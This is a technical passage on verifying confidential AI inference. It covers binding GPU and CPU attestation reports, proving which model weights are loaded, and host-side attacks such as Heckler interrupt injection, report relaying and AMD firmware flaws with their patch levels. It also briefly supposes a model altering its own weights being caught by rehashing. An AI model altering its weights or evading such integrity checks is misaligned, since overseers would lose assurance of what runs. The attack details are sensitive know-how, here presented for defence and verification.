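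The amount of unmeasured data is large. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that a standard loader took 287 seconds to load the 59 GiB of GPT-OSS-120B weights onto a confidential B300. The GPU had finished its startup measurements before the first byte arrived, so those measurements don't cover the weights.

The next table applies the four labels to an H100 in the running example. "Bound if checked" again means that measured guest code must enforce the check.

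| Item | In the GPU's report? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS, fuses and GPU firmware | Yes | Measured by the GPU |
| NVIDIA driver in the guest's kernel | No | Bound if checked, usually as part of the root filesystem |
| CUDA software and model server | No | Bound if checked, through the root filesystem or container policy |
| CUDA kernels | No | Bound if checked as files; kernels compiled at run time depend on the compiler and its inputs |
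| Model weights | No | Bound if guest software checks a hash before sending them |
| Prompts and KV cache | No | Not covered |

Prompts don't need a reference value because they are the user's own data and change with each request. The user needs evidence that the software handling the prompts keeps them private, and this evidence comes from the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues note that a compromised VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

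Future hardware will change how data reaches the GPU, but probably not what the GPU's report covers. Trusted I/O will let the GPU read and write the guest's private memory directly, which removes the need for the shared buffer. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell, although Linux 6.19 had added initial support for Trusted I/O. The guest will still load the weights after the GPU has started, so the GPU's report won't include them.

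### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's

In the simplest arrangement, the guest verifies the GPU. A program in the guest sends the GPU a fresh nonce at boot, checks the GPU's report, and halts if anything is wrong. WhatsApp's service does this. The remote user receives only the CPU's report, so her evidence about the GPU is indirect. She knows which software the guest started, and that this software would have halted if the GPU had failed the check.

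As with other bound items, that reasoning works only if the signed CPU-side values cover the checking program, its settings and the NVIDIA driver, and if the program halts when a check fails.

The GPU might not force the guest to do the check. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. But Gu and colleagues intercepted the driver's startup sequence and found that the driver and GPU negotiate the keys before attestation, and that the user then chooses whether to set the GPU to READY. Gu and colleagues' account is better evidence because Asad and Grunseid studied performance and took the security properties as given. A verifier should assume that modified guest software could skip the check.

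The service can also send both reports to the user, who can then apply her own rules. For example, she can refuse a VBIOS version on the day someone announces a flaw in it, without waiting for the operator to update the guest. She can also ask for a new GPU report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so without a new one, a user who connects a month later may be relying on a month-old check of the GPU.

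A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't show that the guest is using the GPU that produced the second report. Suppose the guest leaves the GPU check to the user. The operator runs the published guest on machine A, whose GPU has confidential mode switched off. Machine B has a correctly configured GPU. When the user sends a nonce, the operator passes it to both machines. Machine A returns a genuine CPU report and machine B a genuine GPU report. Both are fresh, but the prompts go to machine A's GPU, where the host can read them.

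Using the same nonce for both reports doesn't prevent this, because the operator can relay it. A safer method is for the guest to fetch the GPU's report itself and include it in the hash that goes into REPORT_DATA:

    REPORT_DATA = H(guest's public key ‖ user's nonce ‖ GPU report)

If H is SHA-512, the result exactly fills the 64-byte field. The user recomputes the hash from the GPU report she received and compares it with the signed value. The operator can no longer substitute machine B's report after the guest has produced its own.

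The guest must still check that the report came from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted channel. If it accepted a report over an ordinary network connection, the operator could supply machine B's report before the guest computed the hash. A modified guest could hash any GPU report it received, so the user still has to check the launch measurement and everything bound to it.

| What the user receives | What she can establish | What can still go wrong |
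|---|---|---|
| CPU report only | Which guest software was responsible for checking the GPU | The software skips the check, or did it long ago |
| Both reports, not linked | A genuine guest and a genuine GPU exist | They may be in different machines |
| Both reports, with the GPU's in REPORT_DATA | This guest presented this GPU report | The guest may have obtained the report from another GPU |

The host can also swap the GPU after a successful check. Gu and colleagues assume the attacker can detach and reattach GPUs. A replacement GPU wouldn't have the old session keys, so the driver would have to set up a new session. The guest should then repeat the attestation before it sends any weights or prompts.

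Some services let outside verifiers examine the evidence. Intel's documentation describes Intel Trust Authority checking the confidential VM and NVIDIA's service independently checking the GPU. Unless something links the two sets of evidence, both checks could pass with evidence from different machines. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes design, a key server releases secrets only if both the CPU and the GPU pass. Like releasing disk keys after attestation, this protects the owner's secrets from the host but does much less for the user.

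### Protected memory that nobody measures

The H100 keeps most of its memory in a protected region. A firewall on the GPU stops the host from reading this region over PCIe, the connection between the CPU and the GPU. The firewall shields any model loaded there, including one that has been tampered with, so "protected" doesn't mean "verified".

Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading the GPU's control registers from outside. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of about 4.2 million reads returned something other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, with the mode on. The test shows a large reduction in access, but it doesn't establish whether the remaining fields are harmless, because NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do.

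Gu and colleagues also found gaps in the protection of traffic between the guest and the GPU. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands, but the details of the command queue stay readable in shared memory. A host could watch them, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers didn't use this to steal prompts or weights, but all of the firmware hashes in an attestation report can match even when the GPU has such a weakness.

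Physical attacks are another limit, because the H100's HBM holds weights and prompts unencrypted, whereas a confidential VM's ordinary memory is encrypted. Meta acknowledges that someone could try to intercept the HBM's signals or read data that remains after a loss of power. It argues that the chip's packaging and the speed of the memory interface make this hard, and that the GPU locks memory access during resets. Gu and colleagues place probing of the HBM outside their threat model because opening the package would probably destroy the chip. These are reasonable arguments that the attacks are difficult, but they give less assurance than encryption would.

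Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it does, but its researchers couldn't test a confidential Blackwell GPU because no cloud offered one. Asad and Grunseid also describe data in Blackwell's memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang say a firewall protects the HBM without encryption, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied only the H100.

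Yin and Wang's measurements don't show whether Blackwell's HBM is encrypted. On a B300 in confidential mode, matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed and a memory test ran at 91.2 per cent. Either unencrypted memory or fast encryption hardware could explain the first result. A user who worries about physical attacks should treat the HBM as unencrypted unless NVIDIA documents otherwise for the model in use.

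### Systems with several GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. In bigger machines this traffic passes through NVSwitch chips. A verifier then has to consider the switches and links as well as each GPU.

| Mode | Devices in one confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | One GPU | None over NVLink |
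| Protected PCIe on Hopper | Eight GPUs and four switches | Not encrypted |
| Multi-GPU mode on Blackwell | One, two, four or eight GPUs | Encrypted by the GPUs |

Google Cloud's attestation interface has a separate evidence format for each of these modes.

Hopper's Protected PCIe mode gives the whole set of GPUs and switches to one customer, so no other customer shares the links. NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted, but someone with physical access to the NVLink connections might intercept data derived from prompts. Meta argues that the links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them, though that could change.

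Attestation in this mode covers the switches too. A verifier has to check eight GPU reports and four switch reports, and confirm that the GPU reports have eight different device identifiers, because otherwise one good GPU could supply all eight reports. NVIDIA's claims can also list the physical connections from each GPU to the switches, which helps show that the reports describe one connected system.

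Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink traffic. A user in another NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, reports that an eight-GPU B200 system worked with the version 590 driver. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s, and Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s inside a confidential VM. Both papers come from companies that work on confidential computing. They show that the mode works at useful speeds, but neither team tried to break the encryption.

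Encrypted links let several customers share one machine. The B300 system in Yin and Wang's tests had 15 predefined groups that the host could assign to customers: one group of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two and eight of one. When two confidential VMs ran at the same time, each saw only its own two GPUs.

The host still sets up these groups, using NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software. Yin and Wang note that a customer can check the GPUs' reports and see whether the links appear healthy, but can't verify the Fabric Manager program, its configuration or the switches' routing tables. If NVLink encryption is on and working properly, a false route should expose only encrypted data or interrupt the service. The guest's driver reports the encryption mode, so a remote user again relies on measured guest software to check the mode and refuse to continue if encryption is off.

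According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends encryption to a whole rack, covering every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This protects data as it moves, but a user still needs separate evidence about the model server and its weights.

A GPU in confidential mode isn't always paired with a confidential VM. Super Protocol (2026), which sells confidential AI services, reports that the support announced on 21 October 2026 for existing Grace Blackwell systems is called Confidential Bare Metal. Customers must build and secure the host operating system themselves. A remote user would then have to verify the host too, and couldn't use a launch measurement of a guest to do so.

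## Showing which model weights and GPU code were loaded

A company can advertise a 70-billion-parameter model but save money by serving a smaller one, or by serving the advertised model with its weights rounded to fewer bits (quantisation). Neither substitution changes the GPU's report, or the launch measurement unless that measurement was set up to depend on the weights.

### Testing a hosted model from outside

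Some services appear to substitute models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the shadow APIs. Fingerprint tests are probabilistic, so a failure doesn't prove substitution, and a service that passes may switch models later.

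Quantisation is harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, but accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing. On the MMLU benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 per cent and its 8-bit version 77.84. A statistical comparison of outputs could detect quantisation in the larger models, but not when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. Log probabilities, the model's scores for each piece of text it produces, gave a stronger signal, but many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison.

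An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can do much better. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider and the auditor share the random seed used to pick each token (a word or part of a word). Over 98 per cent of their tokens then match if the provider is honest, and the method distinguishes a 4-bit version of the model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

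*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that the customer of a closed model never has the weights or the seed. Zero-knowledge proofs could show that the provider ran the right computation without revealing the weights, but the most efficient system identified in the paper needs about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt.

The remaining source of evidence is the provider's own hardware. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust option. They measured a throughput loss of under 3 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model handling 64 requests at once. *FlashProve-Next* correctly objects that TEEs move the trust to the chip vendor and work only on certain GPUs, but a customer of a closed model has few practical alternatives.

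### What the user and the weights' owner each want

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes between the model's owner, the user who supplies data and the company that runs the machines. The user wants to know which model answers her prompts. The owner mainly wants to stop anyone from copying the weights. Services use three methods to show what was loaded, which help these parties to different degrees.

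One way to show which weights were loaded is to have a measured program hash them as it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes an open-source model server that puts the digest in either REPORT_DATA, a runtime register, or an IMA log. The user can trust the digest because she can check the code that computed it. As with a measured kernel, the server has to load the same copy that it hashed.

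Another method is to put the weights on a dm-verity volume. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves models from confidential VMs, does this with an open-source tool called Modelwrap, which downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, checks the files against the site's checksums, packs them into a read-only image and computes the root hash. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the measured command line contains the hash of a configuration file, and the guest checks that file before mounting the weights. The configuration commits to the root hash, so different weights give a different launch measurement. For a public model, anyone can run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root hash.

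The third method, which Johnson and colleagues used in their Triton test, is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to an approved guest. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the model provider supplies both the guest image and the encrypted weights. This tells the user little about which model she is using, because the model owner can encrypt any model with the same key and the guest will decrypt it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that the design doesn't protect against a malicious guest image from the model provider, or against an application that logs its inputs.

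| Method | Evidence for the user | Protection for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Measured code reports a digest | Which files the server loaded, if its code hashes what it loads | Reveals altered weights, but doesn't hide them |
| dm-verity volume with a measured root hash | Which files the guest can read as weights | Blocks altered weights, but doesn't hide them |
| Key released after attestation | Little beyond the fact that the key holder approved the guest | Hides the weights from the host |
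| Encrypted volume with a measured root hash | The same as for dm-verity | Blocks altered weights and hides them from the host |

Tinfoil offers the combination in the last row for private models. The model owner still has to read the guest's code before approving its measurement, because a guest with the key can send the decrypted weights elsewhere. Removing a measurement from the approved list stops future key releases but doesn't take the key back from guests that already have it.

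### Hashing a 140 GB model

The sizes below are arithmetic for a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights:

    weights       70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB
    data blocks   140 × 10⁹ ÷ 4,096 ≈ 34.18 million
    hash blocks   267,029 + 2,087 + 17 + 1 = 269,134 ≈ 1.1 GB

As with the root filesystem, the hash tree adds about 0.8 per cent to the image.

Hashing all 140 GB would take 140 seconds at the 1 GB/s that Sommer and colleagues measured for SHA-256 in a confidential VM. Tinfoil built a 183 GB image in 4 minutes 5 seconds, or about 0.75 GB/s. At that rate, building a 140 GB image would take a little over three minutes, including the time to write it, and the builder does this once per model.

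Tinfoil found that dm-verity's checks made loading the weights from a fast disk take about 80 per cent longer. The checks don't slow down inference, because the weights are in the GPU's memory by then.

This model wouldn't fit in the running example's machine, which has 64 GiB of guest memory and one GPU. Even an H100 with 80 GB is too small, so the company would need at least two. A guest that hashes the weights itself would also have to process them in pieces. It could copy each piece into private memory, add it to the running hash and send that copy to a GPU. It should then refuse prompts until the final digest matches the expected one.

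### Changes that leave the weight digest the same

The digest identifies files, but the answers also depend on how the server uses them.

| Item | Possible effect | How to bind it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, a small set of extra weights | Changes the model's behaviour | Hash it with the base model |
| Quantisation during loading | The GPU holds a less precise model | Fix the setting in measured configuration |
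| System prompt | Adds instructions the user doesn't see | Hash it, or put it in the measured image |
| Sampling settings | Change how the server picks each token | Fix them and the code that applies them |
| Cache of compiled GPU kernels | Replaces code that processes prompts | Check its hash, or compile afresh |
| Changes in HBM after loading | Replace the weights in use | Review the code that can write to the GPU |

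*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that includes an adapter in the model's digest and binds the system prompt to each output. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt.

A service can also make quantisation verifiable. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), measured code converts the model inside a TEE, hashes it before and after, and publishes both digests in a signed report. A user who sees the second digest can trace it to the original model. If the server quantises the weights as it loads them, a user can't detect this from a digest of the 16-bit files.

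Sampling errors can do as much damage as a wrong model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and a weight digest couldn't have revealed it. *Quantamination* (2026) notes that providers may also add their own sampling steps, which outside users find increasingly hard to audit.

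Kernel caches are easy to overlook because they look like temporary files. Inference software often compiles GPU kernels for a particular model and GPU, then saves them so that the next start is faster. If the guest loads that cache from the host's disk without checking it, the host can supply its own GPU code, which could corrupt the answers to chosen prompts. Some caches also contain CPU code, which the host could replace with code that copies prompts out of the guest. Compiling the kernels in private memory at every start avoids the problem but takes longer. Checking the cache's hash is faster, but reviewers then have to trust whoever compiled it, because compiled kernels are hard to read. Meta logs its kernel cache separately from its models and prompts.

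Nothing rehashes GPU memory after the weights are loaded, so a server can merge in an adapter or load another model while its reports keep the old digest. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) suggests that if a model tried to change its own weights, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require measured code that repeatedly hashes the weights in use and stops the server when they change, because a digest computed at startup wouldn't reflect the change.

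### Weight files that run code

PyTorch, a library that many model servers use, traditionally saves weights in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. Whoever prepares the file can therefore make the server run code of their choice as it loads the weights, such as code to replace the function that handles prompts.

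If the guest doesn't check the weights file, the host can put code in it that runs unmeasured in a guest with a correct launch measurement. A hash check keeps the host from altering the file, but the file's author may already have hidden code in it. A reviewer could read all of the server's source code and miss the hidden code, and if the weights are secret, outsiders can't inspect the file.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions to run, so it gives a file's author no way to call a function. The file begins with an eight-byte number that gives the length of a header, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers that the loader only has to copy. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous.

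Recent versions of PyTorch by default restrict what a pickle file can do, so a verifier should check that the server hasn't turned the restriction off. Some models also come with Python files that a server runs if its `trust_remote_code` option is on. The measured configuration should turn this option off, or reviewers should treat those files as part of the server.

### Secret weights

A user of an open-weight model can compute the expected digest herself or ask someone she trusts to do it. If the model is secret, she has only the digest the company gives her and learns, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running".

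A digest of the model weights is more useful when it is published in a public log. If the digest is the same next month, the company is still loading the same weights. If every user's app accepts only logged digests, the company can't secretly give one user a special model. But the digest doesn't show how many parameters the model has or how it behaves.

Testing a model inside a TEE can tie the result to the model's hash. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to a guest that both have checked. The guest runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The service that later answers users compares its model's hash with the one in the statement and stops if they differ.

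The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave without a GPU. It scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, against 58.9 per cent for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. It ran at 1.84 tokens a second instead of 202, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12.

Confidential GPUs have since made much larger tests possible. Tinfoil (2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. The overhead was 33 to 38 per cent with tools for inspecting the model's internal activity attached. This result contrasts with *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which calls running an entire large model inside a TEE impractical because of memory limits and overhead.

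A signed score can still mislead. Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so users should specify which tests they require. His prototype checked a Python script rather than a model.

Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model, while keeping its weights secret. They ran it on an H100 attached to a TDX guest in Google's cloud. The prompts came from an unused part of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark, and from a set belonging to Singapore's AI safety institute. The design lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out.

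The trial didn't fully meet that condition. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components was too much work, so some code went uninspected, and the auditors accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the individual builds of the guest's operating system, and Google's own service verified the attestation. The trial therefore gives much weaker assurance against Google than against an outside attacker.

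The paper describes the procedure but doesn't report the model's scores. The procedure ends when the guest releases its results and shuts down. Customers could connect a score with the Gemini model they use only if Google's public service reported the same weight digest, computed by code they can check.

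## Allowing for the unmeasured host

A confidential VM's attestation report contains no hash of the hypervisor, the host's kernel or the emulated devices. This omission is deliberate, because SEV-SNP and TDX are meant to protect the guest no matter what software the host runs. If they succeed, the user in the running example gains nothing from knowing which hypervisor the operator installed.

In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao add that this exclusion doesn't imply that the host is malicious. Host software is large and gives attackers many ways in, so a guest that doesn't depend on it is safer even when the operator is honest. Their argument assumes that the hardware's protections are intact, and it requires the guest to cope with everything the host may still send it.

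### What the host controls while the guest runs

| Under the host's control | Possible harm | Defence in the guest |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupts | A handler runs at a moment the host chose | Limit which interrupts get through |
| Device responses | A malformed reply triggers a bug in a driver | Use few drivers, and check every reply |
| Shared buffers | Data changes after the guest has checked it | Copy it into private memory first |
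| Scheduling | The host pauses the guest and infers what it is doing | Avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets |
| Time | An expired certificate looks valid | Use a protected clock and a signed source for the date |
| Random numbers offered to the guest | An attacker can guess the guest's keys | Use the processor's own generator |
| Whether the guest runs at all | The service stops, or loses contact with one server | Refuse to work without essential checks |

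Reshetova and Bilbao distinguish malformed input from malicious input that is well formed. If a network device reports writing 9,000 bytes into a 2,000-byte buffer, the input is malformed, and a driver that checks the length can reject it. A false date can be well formed, which makes it harder to recognise. Suppose somebody steals the key behind a certificate that expired in June. If the host sets the guest's clock back to May, the guest may accept the thief's server as genuine.

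The threat model excludes denial of service, but the host can also interrupt service selectively. If the model server downloads a list of withdrawn keys at startup, the host can block only that connection. The server then has to refuse prompts, because continuing with an old list would let the host bring a withdrawn key back into use.

The host schedules the guest's virtual processors, so it can learn a lot about the guest's behaviour. It can stop a virtual processor, observe which pages the guest touches, and compare the encrypted memory before and after. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) cites two earlier attacks, Hypertheft and Ciphersteal, that used visible ciphertext to leak neural networks' weights and users' inputs. An AI service therefore has good reason to require ciphertext hiding, which it can do through the SEV-SNP guest policy.

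### Heckler and the interrupt fixes

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current program and run a handler in the kernel. Guests need interrupts. Linux relies on timer interrupts to switch between programs, and a virtual network card uses an interrupt to signal that a packet has arrived. The hypervisor delivers these interrupts, so it can also send ones that no device caused.

*Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a host can break into confidential VMs by injecting interrupts. Most interrupt handlers leave the interrupted program's data alone, but a few change it, and the researchers used those few to alter running programs. On both SEV-SNP and TDX, they bypassed authentication in OpenSSH, which handles remote logins, and in sudo, which grants administrator rights. On SEV-SNP, they also changed the results of statistical and text-analysis programs.

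The Heckler attack happens after launch, so an operator who used it on the model server would have had full control of the guest, and the guest's attestation report would still have matched the reference value.

TDX was less vulnerable than SEV-SNP. The researchers tried all 256 interrupt numbers on both platforms. On SEV-SNP, every one reached the guest, and 12 visibly affected applications. TDX hardware dropped almost all of the low-numbered ones, and only one number affected applications. That number, which caused problems on both platforms, is the one Linux reserves for old 32-bit system calls.

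Schlüter and colleagues told Intel and AMD about it in September 2023, and a patch to the guest's kernel fixed it on both platforms. The other 11 interrupts were still a problem on AMD in March 2024, and the researchers considered AMD's existing defences insufficient. AMD has since added Secure AVIC, which lets the guest list the interrupts that the host may send. It needs a recent processor and support in the guest's kernel.

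### Hardening that a verifier can see

SEV-SNP already had an older feature, restricted injection, that limits the host to one kind of notification. The guest then looks up what happened and decides how to respond. Like Secure TSC, AMD's protected clock, it has a switch that the launch digest covers. In the sev-snp-measure command for the 64 GiB guest, the feature value would change like this:

    SEV-SNP and DebugSwap      0x021
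    + restricted injection     0x008
    + Secure TSC               0x200
    new value                  0x229

If the digest computed with 0x229 matches the report, both features are on. The report has no separate field for them, so a verifier who only copies the operator's expected digest won't know whether they are on. Secure TSC stops the host from changing the clock's speed, but it doesn't supply the date, which has to come from a signed network source.

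Some protections have their own field in the report. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that a malicious hypervisor could use to attack a guest from the other thread of the same processor core. AMD has released fixes and rates the flaw's severity as low or medium, depending on the scoring version. A guest policy that forbids multithreading should also block the attack, and the verifier can read that policy in the report.

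Device hardening leaves no such trace. Most virtual disks and network cards use virtio, a standard in which the guest and host exchange requests through queues in shared memory. A virtio driver that checks the host's replies keeps a private list of its outstanding requests and rejects a reply to a request it never made, or one that claims more data than the buffer could hold. The kernel can also filter devices. If the model server needs only a network card, a disk and a GPU, the kernel can ignore anything else the host presents, so the drivers for thousands of other devices never process the host's input.

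Another option is to put a small, more privileged layer beneath the guest's operating system, as Coconut SVSM does. This layer, often called a paravisor, can vet interrupts and emulate some devices inside protected memory, so the operating system needs fewer changes, but the user has to trust more code. Rezabek and colleagues point out that outsiders need the paravisor's source code to compute a reference value, and that Microsoft's paravisor for Azure was closed-source until the company released OpenHCL.

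| Protection | Evidence for the verifier |
|---|---|
| Restricted injection, Secure AVIC, Secure TSC | The launch digest, if she computes it with those switches on |
| No multithreading; ciphertext hiding | The guest policy field |
| Paravisor | The launch digest and the privilege-level field |
| TDX's own interrupt filtering | The TDX module's measurement and version |
| Device filter, checked virtio drivers, the 32-bit system-call fix, safe random numbers | Only the identity of the measured kernel and its settings |

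Most of the hardening is in the last row, so it is hardest to confirm on a cloud where the SEV-SNP launch digest covers only the firmware.

### Flaws that make the report false

Heckler leaves the report accurate about the launch, but an attack on the hardware's own protections can make the report wrong, in which case checking the measurements will not help.

ETH Zurich researchers published two such attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that malicious host firmware could undermine the secure processor's protections, read and change guest memory, and forge the measurement in a report. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde) achieved similar results with a malicious hypervisor on two generations of AMD processors.

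AMD treated both Fabricked and Breakfast as vulnerabilities, and Giersfeld and colleagues report that AMD accepted Breakfast as within SEV-SNP's threat model. The machine's operator has to install the firmware packages that contain the fixes, so the user can only refuse reports from machines without them. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the minimum patch levels for Fabricked, and a May bulletin from AMD (2026) gives those for Breakfast. A patch level is a set of version numbers, including one for the SNP firmware, one for the secure processor's boot loader (BL) and one for its operating system (TEE).

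| Processor | Fixed against Fabricked | Fixed against Breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | SNP at least 0x1D | SNP at least 0x1D |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | SNP at least 0x1C | BL at least 0xC |
| EPYC 9005 | SNP at least 0x5 | TEE at least 0x2 |

For the EPYC 7003, AMD also lists mitigation bit 4. The table in AMD's Fabricked bulletin includes older products, although the summary mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", which here would mean the 9005 series. A verifier should apply the minimums to all the products in the table.

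Requiring a minimum patch level is useful because the chip's signing key depends on the patch level. According to AMD's firmware specification, the secure processor can derive keys for its current version and for older versions. A host that stays on vulnerable firmware therefore shouldn't be able to produce a report signed with the key for a patched version. This protection fails if someone has extracted the chip's root secret, as researchers did on the Milan generation (EPYC 7003). The host can also set the firmware to leave reports unsigned, in which case the signature field contains zeros and the verifier has to reject the report.

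The verifier should apply the same minimum to the launch patch level. Edgeless Systems describes that field as the lowest level the guest ever ran with. A guest that started on vulnerable firmware may have been altered before the host installed the fix.

Users learn about these flaws late. The researchers reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, and the public bulletin followed on 14 April 2026. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde note that cloud providers have to hear about a flaw before their clients so that they can install the patch, yet in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. A provider could have studied the fixed firmware for about four months before its customers had a reason to demand a higher patch level.

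Neither team tested Intel's processors, whose relevant parts are closed and undocumented, so the teams' results are not evidence that TDX is immune. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde do mention a Google review that found no weakness in how TDX handles malicious host firmware.

### Who holds the machine

An attestation report can identify a chip but not its location. The company in the running example could advertise a well-known cloud but keep the server in its own office, and the user would receive an equally valid report.

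The difference matters because the hardware isn't guaranteed to withstand a determined attacker with physical access. Memory encryption protects against someone who removes the memory chips and reads them, but AMD and Intel don't guarantee protection against active tampering, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. Rezabek and colleagues cite demonstrations of such attacks that cost less than $1,000, and write that recent physical attacks have extracted the keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. Anyone with such a key can forge reports for software that never ran.

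AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) describes an attack that may let someone with physical access run their own code on the secure processor. AMD considers this attack outside its threat model too, but released extra protection against it. Bit 5 of the attestation report's platform information shows whether a machine has that protection. On the EPYC 7003, the update didn't change the boot loader's version number, so a verifier who checks only that number couldn't tell whether the update was installed.

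Custody also involves the protocol. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) built a mathematical model of SEV-SNP's software interface in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* and found that messages between a guest and the secure processor aren't tied to a particular machine. They show several ways to exploit this, including one that compromises the integrity of attestation reports.

A simple remedy is a list of permitted chips. SEV-SNP reports can include a chip identifier, and TDX evidence includes a unique processor identifier. Someone who knows which processors are in a guarded data centre publishes their identifiers, and the verifier rejects any report whose identifier is blank or not on the list. Meta publishes host identities for WhatsApp's service. The list needs an update whenever the operator replaces a server, and its accuracy depends on the person who compiled it. It also can't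 show that a listed machine is still in the data centre.

AMD's separate signing keys for cloud providers offer a coarser version. A provider that enrols with AMD gets its own key seed, and AMD prepares the key derived from that seed for each machine the provider names. A report signed with this key links the machine to an enrolled provider. But the provider chooses the machines, and AMD's specification doesn't describe any inspection of where they are.

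### Proof of Cloud

Rezabek and colleagues' proposal, Proof of Cloud, adds evidence from a second source, the cloud provider. Its stronger version, for customers who rent a whole physical machine, works roughly as follows:

1. A TPM in the host, with a certificate from the cloud provider, records how the host booted. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology extends that record to the hypervisor.
2. The host gives the guest a virtual TPM, whose signing key is available only if the physical TPM's registers hold the expected values.
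3. The guest obtains a TDX report and a signed quote from the virtual TPM.
4. The verifier checks Intel's certificates for the report and the provider's certificates for the quote. It then compares the boot measurements that appear in both. For example, RTMR[0] and PCRs 1 and 7 should reflect the same firmware settings.

Comparing the measurements in a TDX report with those in a TPM quote is meant to catch an operator who takes the report from a machine in its office and the quote from a rented one. The measurements may not match without extra software in the guest, because TDX and the TPM group events differently. The firmware measurement in PCR 0 isn't distinctive enough by itself to link the report to the quote.

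The researchers built a prototype on Google Cloud's physical TDX machines and report that its overheads are practical. They also formally prove that the design resists relayed evidence, even if the host's software is malicious. The proposal doesn't yet work for the running example's SEV-SNP guest, since AMD's hardware has no runtime registers to compare.

Proof of Cloud requires the user to trust the provider's physical security. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for a bribed technician or a provider acting under a secret government order. If the link to the TPM fails, the user is no worse off than with the ordinary TDX report alone.

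### Attesting the host as well

Proof of Cloud's version for whole machines also verifies the hypervisor, which goes against the principle that the host doesn't matter. The case for verifying it is that several attacks of the past few years, including Heckler, Fabricked and Breakfast, needed a host running malicious software, as do many side-channel attacks. If the user could confirm that the host had booted a known hypervisor on unmodified firmware, an operator would have to find a bug in that software before trying any of these attacks. Rezabek and colleagues add that a cloud's customers otherwise have no view of the hypervisor.

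Measuring the host as well would be hard to do properly. A provider's hypervisor, host kernel and board firmware are often proprietary, and they change with every security update. Users would need reference values for all of them, plus a reason to believe that the software behind those values is harmless. A provider may also be reluctant to publish which versions it runs, because that would help attackers find unpatched machines. The guest can't measure the host, so the evidence has to come from a separate TPM that the user must also trust.

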